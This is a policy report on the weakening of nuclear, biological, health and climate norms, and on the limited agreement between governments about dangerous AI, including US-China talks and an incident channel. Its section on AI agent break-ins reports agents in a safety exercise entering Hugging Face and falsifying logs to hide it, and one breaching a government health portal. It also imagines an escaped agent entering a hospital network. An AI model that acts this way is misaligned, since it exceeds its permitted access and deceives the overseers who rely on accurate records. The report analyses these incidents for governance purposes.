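None of the three governments rejects limits in principle. Russia wants to keep the old limits for now. The United States wants a new treaty that includes China, and China answers that the country with the largest arsenal cannot pass its responsibility to others. Formally, this is application contestation, since the dispute is about who should accept limits and when, but in practice no limits apply to anyone. If the dispute over China lasts for years, the norm could disappear from practice without any government rejecting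 it. Zimmermann and colleagues allow for this possibility only in their condition that the dispute must not become permanent.

Other conduct suggests that these norms are weakening. According to Soha, President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would strengthen its nuclear deterrent and no longer publish the size of its arsenal, which outside researchers put at nearly 300 warheads. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, up from about 350 four years earlier.

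### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear tests

The 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it, and failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that one important reason was a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international safeguards.

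Neither side rejected the norm against spreading nuclear weapons. They disagreed about whether Iran had broken it and whether other states may enforce it by bombing. The 2022 conference also failed over a particular state's conduct, in that case Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that the latest conference might have failed over something else if not over Iran. Russia, China and Iran also blocked a separate decision on improving the review process.

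The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the American delegate as saying that the conference may have lost its relevance. Russia's delegate complained that many delegations had come only to settle scores with "cultural and civilizational opponents". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legal obligations remain in force. No additional state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test in 2006, so the failed meetings are the main evidence that the norm against acquiring them is weakening.

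The disarmament norm is weaker. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The last version no longer mentioned a successor to New START or a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. All five still accept the treaty's obligation to pursue disarmament, but they agreed more readily on these deletions than on any limit to their own forces. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that support for the treaty remains strong in words but that governments have done little to act on it.

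This weakness may spread to the other norms in the cluster. Nakamitsu warned the five nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promise not to acquire the bomb if the five did not keep theirs. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right about procedural fairness, a government that thinks the treaty restricts only the weak may stop arguing about how it is applied and reject it instead. So far there has been little sign of this at the conference. A group including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility, but its aim was to strengthen the treaty.

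Despite recent talk of resuming nuclear tests, only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and his officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020. China says it is keeping to its moratorium. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

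At the 2026 conference the United States tried to remove language supporting the test ban, but the large majority of states that support the treaty kept it in. On 21 May the United States, Britain and France issued a statement in favour of better ways to detect tests of any size. The dispute therefore concerns whether others are complying. The norm would be vulnerable if one major power tested openly, because others have said they would follow.

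### Biological weapons

Governments have not openly challenged the ban on biological weapons. More than 185 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none claims a right to such weapons. Governments appeal to the ban even when they accuse their rivals. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States has judged in annual reports since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

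The open dispute over the Biological Weapons Convention is about verification. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections that governments had spent more than six years negotiating. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose military and commercial secrets. The members set up a new working group on verification in 2022, but in December 2024 Russia blocked a deal that most of the others were ready to accept. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This suggests that the American objection to any form of verification has at least softened.

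The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that could kill millions, but it has a support staff of about four people, and only about half its members submit the yearly declarations on laboratories and outbreaks that they have promised each other. These problems are evidence that the regime is weak, but they have existed for many years, so they don't suggest that it is getting weaker.

It is not known whether governments' conduct has changed. In 1985 no government defended germ weapons in public, yet the secret Soviet programme was under way. Someone applying the same tests then would have found a widely accepted norm and some unproven American accusations, much as they would today. In 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of new laboratories at a Russian military site near Moscow that had been part of the Soviet programme. The laboratories could be for defensive research,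 and outside observers cannot tell whether they are.

### Information and samples in an outbreak

Two norms matter when a new disease appears: governments should report the outbreak promptly, and they should share samples and genetic sequences so that scientists elsewhere can develop tests and vaccines.

Governments have mostly disputed what they should receive in return for sharing virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu, because companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a scheme for pandemic influenza, under which laboratories share viruses and manufacturers provide vaccines, money or other benefits. Indonesia's refusal led to clearer rules for sharing, so this dispute over how to apply the norm (application contestation) strengthened it.

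The Pandemic Agreement is an attempt to do the same for other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Italy and Iran. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. But governments left the details of how countries share pathogens and benefits to an annex, which they meant to finish by May 2026 but have not. States cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

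The United States presents a stronger challenge to the norm of sharing. It rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026. It objects mainly to the WHO itself, which it accuses of mishandling COVID-19 and giving in to political pressure. It still wants other countries to share data and samples, and has sought access to them in return for aid. Since December 2025 it has signed separate health agreements with African governments, beginning with Kenya. The norm of sharing could survive in this form, but sharing would be slower to start when a new outbreak occurs in a country without an agreement.

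Governments' record of sharing information about outbreaks has been mixed for years. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 within days of identifying it. Other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which showed health ministries that a country can be penalized for reporting honestly. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers on the origins of the COVID-19 virus said that China had still not provided genetic sequences from early patients. Neither case shows a clear trend, and there is no reliable count of outbreaks that governments concealed, either before 2020 or since.

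### Collective action on climate

Climate change is the clearest case of a major power rejecting the belief behind a norm. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and in the same month he ordered its withdrawal from the underlying 1992 convention. In February his administration repealed the legal finding behind federal limits on greenhouse gases. The administration has thus rejected the norm of acting against climate change as well as the belief that the danger is serious, which in Krasner's terms is the principle behind the regime.

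Other governments mostly argue about how to apply the norm. Poorer countries want more money from richer ones, and oil producers resist any plan to phase out fossil fuels. At the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not mention one. The United States sent no delegation, but the governments that attended reaffirmed the Paris Agreement. No other member had left the agreement by the time the American withdrawal took effect.

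No other state followed when the United States first left the Paris Agreement in 2020, although the United States rejoined within four months. The International Court of Justice strengthened the legal basis for the norm of limiting greenhouse gas emissions in July 2025, when it advised unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from them. The opinion is not itself binding.

Countries were already falling well short of the norm. Only about a dozen submitted their new climate plans by the February 2025 deadline, though more than 110 had done so by the Belém conference. The UN Environment Programme estimated that global emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024, to a record 57.7 billion tonnes, and that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C before the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar power and batteries explain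 part of that improvement, so the norm can't be credited with all of it. Limiting warming depends on the sum of countries' efforts, so the withdrawal of one very large emitter does serious damage, but the others' cuts still help.

### Withdrawals and the liberal order

The American departures are part of a wider withdrawal. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted about 200 withdrawals by all countries from 493 intergovernmental organisations between 1945 and 2014, or nearly three a year. At that rate, all countries together would take about 12 years to make 35 withdrawals, the number of non-UN bodies on Trump's list.

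The comparison makes the change look larger than it is. Many of the 66 are not organisations that a state can leave in the usual sense. One is a department of the UN secretariat, and others are informal coalitions or funds. The list also comes from a single government. Its most important items for catastrophic risks are the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. It does not include the IAEA or any treaty on nuclear or biological weapons.

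The Munich Security Report 2026, published for an annual conference of political leaders and security officials, described the liberal international order as "under destruction". Börzel (2026), in *The Resilience of the Liberal International Order*, replies that an order can be contested without collapsing. She says the report's case rests mainly on American "bulldozer politics", in which the United States leaves institutions and violates their core norms, even towards its closest allies. She counters that membership in major international organisations has grown, that the International Criminal Court has lost only two members, and that 58 members of the World Trade Organization have joined a substitute for its paralysed appeals body. World trade reached a record in 2025.

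Earlier data support her. In *Against the Tide*, Lenz and Schmidtke (2025) coded 32,675 paragraphs from the annual reports and summit communiqués of 28 regional organisations between 1980 and 2019. They looked for statements of commitment to democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and for concrete actions or institutions cited in support. Neither kind of commitment declined across most organisations. A rise in the number of autocratic members weakened an organisation's commitment, but populist parties in the governments of liberal states did not. The data are self-reported and end before the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the second Trump administration.

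Membership is a poor measure of how strong these norms are. Almost every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but three of its conferences in a row have failed. The International Criminal Court has kept nearly all its members, but the Shenzhen declaration, issued by three governments that do not belong to the court, calls the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance" and warns the court not to abuse its jurisdiction. That comes close to rejecting the principle that leaders must answer for the worst crimes.

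Börzel's evidence on reactions to breaches is also mixed. Western governments punished Russia for invading Ukraine, but she acknowledges that they were reluctant to condemn American attacks on Venezuela and Iran. She is right that one government's withdrawals do not amount to collapse, but her examples mainly concern trade, territory and human rights rather than catastrophic risks. The Munich report's claim is similarly broad. The liberal order could weaken considerably while states still agreed not to make biological weapons, as they did when half of them were communist or non-aligned.

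### Which norms have declined?

The next table applies the tests to each norm separately. The judgements are this report's own.

| Norm | Main dispute | Conduct | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using nuclear weapons | Exceptions in military doctrine | No use since 1945 | Dispute, with some warning signs |
| Not spreading nuclear weapons | Iran's compliance and attacks on its sites | No new nuclear state since 2006 | Dispute |
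| Not testing nuclear weapons | Alleged secret tests | No known test since 2017 | Dispute |
| Limiting and reducing nuclear arsenals | Who must accept limits, and when | No treaty limits since February 2026, some arsenals growing | Decline |
| Not making biological weapons | Verification | Unknown | Evidence too thin |
| Reporting outbreaks and sharing samples | Terms of sharing and the WHO's role | Mixed, with no clear trend | Dispute over the norm, weaker institution |
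| Cutting emissions together | American rejection, and who pays elsewhere | Emissions still rising, but most states remain committed | Decline in the United States, dispute elsewhere |

Of the judgements that show decline, the one on nuclear arsenals is the least certain, because it covers less than a year without a treaty. American and Russian limits also lapsed for 14 months after START I expired in December 2009, until New START entered into force, but the two governments were then close to agreement and had said they would continue to act in the spirit of the old treaty. By November 2026 they had agreed only to hold a dialogue. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to hold dialogue on nuclear risks* quotes Trump as saying of nuclear weapons at the Shenzhen summit, "It's very hard to give them up as a leader of a country."

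## How much do governments agree about dangerous AI?

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen. Governments have practiced nuclear restraint for 80 years, but they first met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI in 2023. Few norms about these dangers are old enough to have weakened, so it makes more sense to ask how far any have formed.

Governments can agree in words, on duties or in conduct. A statement that AI should stay under human control is agreement in words. A promise to tell another government within 24 hours if an AI system breaks into a computer network in that government's territory is a duty, because others can judge whether a government has kept it. A government that reports such a break-in, even though doing so embarrasses one of its own companies, shows agreement in conduct. Agreement in words or on duties does not guarantee conduct. The Soviet Union,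 for example, ran a secret germ-weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Governments can also act alike without a written agreement.

### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either accidentally or deliberately. In Krasner's terms, the signatories had stated a shared principle. They promised to study the risks together, develop policies at home and meet again, but none of them accepted a task with a deadline.

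The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to setting a specific duty. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work together to identify thresholds above which an AI model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

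The AI summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a statement that dealt mainly with making AI inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation and told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain wanted more attention to some of the dangers and the United States wanted less, a difference that the list of signatories does not show.

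Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States, Britain and China were all among them. The declaration covers access to AI, skills, scientific uses and economic growth, as well as secure and trustworthy AI, and its measures are voluntary. But Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement did not mean that the administration had changed its mind since Paris.

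| Text | Who endorsed it | Severe or catastrophic risk | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Central | To study risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Central | To work on risk thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Marginal | To keep discussing governance |
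| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Marginal | Voluntary cooperation |

The number of endorsements roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but the statements about danger became weaker. The additional signatures are therefore poor evidence that governments agree more about dangerous AI, and the texts suggest that they moved on to easier subjects.

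In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of public institutes that test AI models, and its members have since run joint tests. This work costs money and requires the institutes to share methods, so it is better evidence of agreement than another declaration. But China does not belong to the network, and joint testing does not oblige any member to stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in the tests.

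At a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calling for clear chains of command. The United States and China declined to endorse it, even though it was voluntary. Nine months later, an American official announced that the two countries' presidents had agreed on something very similar.

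### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments and must summarize the evidence every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

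The panel and the dialogue place almost no duties on states. The resolution requires the panel's reports to be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy, and the dialogue produces a summary by its chairs, not decisions. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI. A government can therefore support them without accepting any limit on its own laboratories or armed forces.

Even so, the United States turned against the panel, which its delegation called an overreach. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Few governments can have felt threatened by a yearly summary of research, so the vote was mainly about whether the UN should have any role in AI. By contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated after the September summit that the UN should have a central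 role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November 2026, 57 states voted in committee against a draft on the UN's role, which suggests that the United States is no longer so isolated on this question.

### Agreement among scientists

Scientists agree more than governments do. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek to increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these things. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has also compiled a shared list of extreme risks from AI.

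The Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025 and followed by a 2026 edition, concerns research. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the first edition, including academics from the United States and China and staff of leading AI companies. They sorted the needed research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of systems already in use. They also looked for research that competitors could share without harming their own interests, reasoning that no competitor gains if AI causes a disaster. Sharing such research resembles the best-effort case described earlier, in which one published safety technique can protect everybody.

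None of this amounts to agreement between governments, because the contributors signed for themselves and have no authority to bind a state. A professor also loses nothing by endorsing a ban on self-improving AI, while a president who accepted one might give up a military or economic lead. And people can agree on which questions to study but disagree completely about what to do with the answers.

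Governments can also take part in a scientific review without accepting its conclusions. About 30 countries, the UN and other international bodies nominated experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The United States backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, published a year later, which still had many American contributors.

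In Adler's account of nuclear arms control, scientists were in contact years before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and officials eventually adopted the arms controllers' ideas. Agreement among AI scientists may be at a similar early stage, which is a reason not to dismiss it, but no government has adopted the Beijing red lines as policy.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second meeting followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule was narrow, and it was easy to agree on because neither government had expressed any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

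The 2026 dialogue began as part of trade talks. Officials met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the talks on AI. According to China's commerce ministry, they had already held a first session. The arrangement lets the governments exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which Keohane's theory supports. But the AI talks could also fail if the trade relationship collapses, and the current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

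ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two governments published after Xi's state visit to Washington. The texts are nearly identical except for one term. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November", and the State Council expected it "in November".

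"Super intelligence" (SI) in the American text means AI in general, not just superintelligence in the usual, narrower sense. Trump adopted the term because he dislikes the word "artificial". The different terms probably do not affect what the agreement covers, but the two governments gave different impressions of whether they had agreed on a term. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI". The Chinese government published its text the next day without the term.

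VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, citing the Russian broadcaster RT, reports that Trump said he and Xi did not spend much time on AI at the summit, and that they spent most of that time on his new name for the technology. He also ruled out sharing American advances, saying that a country that is far ahead does not want to share.

Similar wording has hidden a difference between the US and Chinese governments before. After the May summit in Beijing, both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the White House presented a set of practical deals, while the Chinese government presented a doctrine about how the two powers should treat each other.

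### What happened in November

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. His description was more specific than the September texts, which mentioned neither testing nor human judgment.

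The presidents did discuss AI on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention a session of the dialogue, the incident channel or any exchange of testing practices. It records Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The White House had published no account by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The leaders' conversation may count as the promised exchange, but neither government has publicly described a working session between officials.

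The main reported result came from Bessent. In a television interview on 20 November, he called it very important that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
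- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three versions would permit different things. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the third version because a human launched the operation. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether the drones' part counts as a major military action. It breaks the first if choosing a target is a military decision. "Involved" could also mean that someone approves each target, that someone approves the overall plan, or only that someone is watching and could stop the attack.

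Both countries' existing policies allow the weaker meanings. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. At UN talks, China has proposed banning only autonomous weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. This ban would not cover a weapon with a working stop button. Each government could therefore endorse human involvement without cancelling any weapon it is known to be developing.

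No Chinese official has publicly confirmed the military pledge in Bessent's terms. Xi's words in the Chinese account are vaguer and cover all AI. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The United States is meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous systems. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The command does not contradict the pledge, because the two governments have not agreed on what the pledge requires.

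### When an AI agent breaks in

The incident channel responds to a problem that became real in 2026. Reuters reported, according to the US government's overseas broadcaster VOA, that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

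Official positions on warnings changed after these incidents. VietNamNet reports that Bessent proposed a system of incident notices when he met He in New York in September, amid concern about cyberattacks, biological misuse and malfunctioning autonomous systems. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for the dialogue. The timing and subject suggest that the break-ins influenced him, although neither report quotes him saying so.

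The incidents had less visible effect on the American attitude to limits. Just before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed this was China's position too. He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he feared the United States would lose its lead. By 20 November he was speaking of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He rejected regulations that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" and named no rule he would accept. This change of tone followed both a friendly meeting with Xi and a series of AI incidents, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

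On cyberattacks, Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The agents that entered Hugging Face ran on American models, though he may have been thinking only of deliberate attacks. If American officials assume that the danger is Chinese, they have less reason to prepare to issue warnings themselves, which would make a warning system harder to run.

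An imagined case shows what the American and Chinese governments still have to settle. An American company is testing an AI agent, which escapes and enters a Shanghai hospital's network.

First, the company has to notice the incident and tell the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may have no information to share with the other.

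Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent is one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the company stopped its agent before the hospital lost any service, the United States would have to report the incident under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's.

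VietNamNet reports that neither government has said which agency will use the channel. Triolo thinks it would need technical staff. Melanie Sisson, a colleague of Chan's at Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about the most dangerous cases, such as an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

Finally, the Chinese government has to believe the explanation. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim of a break-in cannot easily tell them apart. The company's records might help, but they could also reveal how its agent works and where the hospital's defences are weak. And if agents can falsify logs, as agents at Hugging Face tried to do, even an honest government might pass on a false account.

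*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A 1971 agreement between the American and Soviet governments is a more useful comparison. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement specified what each side had to report and how quickly, whereas the United States and China have so far agreed only that a channel for incidents should exist.

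A communication channel between governments is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. AI incidents are likely to happen at similarly tense moments.

### Where the two governments agree and disagree

The table sorts the main subjects by how far agreement between the United States and China has gone. The classification is this report's own.

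| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Human judgment in command | AI always under human control | Words |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the presidents agreed | General human control only | Words, reported by one side |
| Warning of serious incidents | A direct channel | A direct channel | A promised channel, with no defined duties |
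| Misuse by non-state actors | A subject for the dialogue | Supports joint action against misuse | Words, in separate statements |
| Testing before release | Exchange of best practices | Exchange of views on risks | An American expectation |
| Limits on the pace of development | Must stay ahead | No public offer to slow down | None |
| The UN's role | Rejects global governance | Wants a central UN role | Opposed |

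Misuse by non-state actors should be one of the easier subjects to agree on. Bessent wants to discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, and in October 2023 a Chinese government initiative on AI governance called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The two governments give up less by restricting third parties than by restricting themselves. The superpowers were in a similar position in the 1960s, when both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from everybody else. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because a bomb requires rare materials that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it.

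China and the United States may disagree less about the pace of AI development than Xi's and Trump's speeches suggest. Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins". But human control is a requirement about how AI behaves, so a government can call for it while developing AI as fast as possible. Xi has not publicly offered to slow down, and if Trump was right in September that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, the two governments agree that there should be no limit, a shared position that does nothing to reduce the risk.

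Both governments have a reason to keep racing. Chris McGuire, a former American official cited by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is greatest when two states are nearly level and not very worried about losing control. McGuire also thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

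The United States accepts one limit on the speed of AI development, and it applies only to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best chip Chinese firms could buy was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence. Trump conceded that China would develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan says the United States aims to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same when he insisted that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition.

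The two probably can't be separated so neatly. Exchanging testing practices would tell each side something about what the other's models can do. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips and export controls remain among the hardest subjects between the United States and China. A Chinese official who thinks the United States is trying to hold China back will look for that purpose in its safety proposals, and an American official who thinks China is trying to catch up will worry about what Chinese engineers could learn from a test.

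The two governments also mean different things by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" as well as to avoid physical dangers. A model that criticised the Communist Party would be unsafe in this sense. American officials have tested Chinese models for the political views they repeat, and Bessent considers the American lead itself a safety measure. If he is right, anything that helps China catch up makes the world more dangerous. A Chinese government that held the same belief about its own models would conclude that helping America makes the world more dangerous. The two governments could therefore sign a declaration in favour of safe AI while each still regarded the other's progress as the main threat to it.

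## Which treaties and institutions suit a given amount of agreement?

The American and Chinese governments agree that people should control AI, but they have accepted almost no duties towards each other. Governments in this position can still make treaties, because good design can partly replace shared norms. Two governments that interpret a principle differently can agree on an exact number instead. If each doubts the other's honesty, they can check compliance with counts and inspections. If neither feels any obligation to comply, they can give members a benefit and withhold it from states that break the rules.

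These substitutes have drawbacks. Exact numbers go out of date, inspectors cost money and may learn secrets, and some party must be willing to withhold the benefit. In the earlier cost formula, the parties spend more on negotiation and monitoring to reduce the chance of undetected cheating.

### Five forms of agreement

An incident channel requires the least agreement. The parties can go on competing and only need to believe that a misunderstood accident could harm them both, so governments can set up a channel quickly after a shock. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention that requires members to notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could seriously affect another country.

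But a channel carries only what a government knows and chooses to report. Fallout is hard to conceal, so governments lose little by promising to report it. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may never learn where the agent came from, so a government would be more tempted to break a promise to report such incidents. A channel like the one the United States and China have announced also does nothing to prevent the next incident.

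Governments that want to limit the same conduct can agree to do so even if they disagree about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for this in the 1990s. For example, two people can support the same law to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks humans have duties to nature and the other because he hopes the species will yield a new medicine.

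In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to scholars of AI policy rather than to states. They propose that researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers cooperate on selected projects while keeping their own views. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China argue similarly that governments can accept the same specific statements for different reasons. According to Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, they think misunderstandings explain more of the mistrust between East and West than people often suppose.

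Gabbott's examples include a Chinese industry alliance and a White House draft that both call for AI to treat disadvantaged people fairly. But two governments can both endorse fairness and disagree completely about what it requires, which is nearly the opposite of what Sunstein described. Gabbott herself points to China's use of AI surveillance against minorities, and warns that shallow accords are no foundation for lasting agreements. An incompletely theorised agreement has to specify conduct, such as a maximum size for training runs, the computations in which developers create or modify an AI model.

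The weakness of such an agreement appears when circumstances change. Suppose one government accepts a limit on training because it fears losing control of an AI system, and another because it fears its rival will pull ahead. The limit suits both until engineers discover how to build an equally dangerous system with a tenth of the computation. The first government will then want a lower limit, but the second may prefer to keep the current one, especially if its own engineers made the discovery. They can't settle the matter by appealing to a shared principle, because they never had one.

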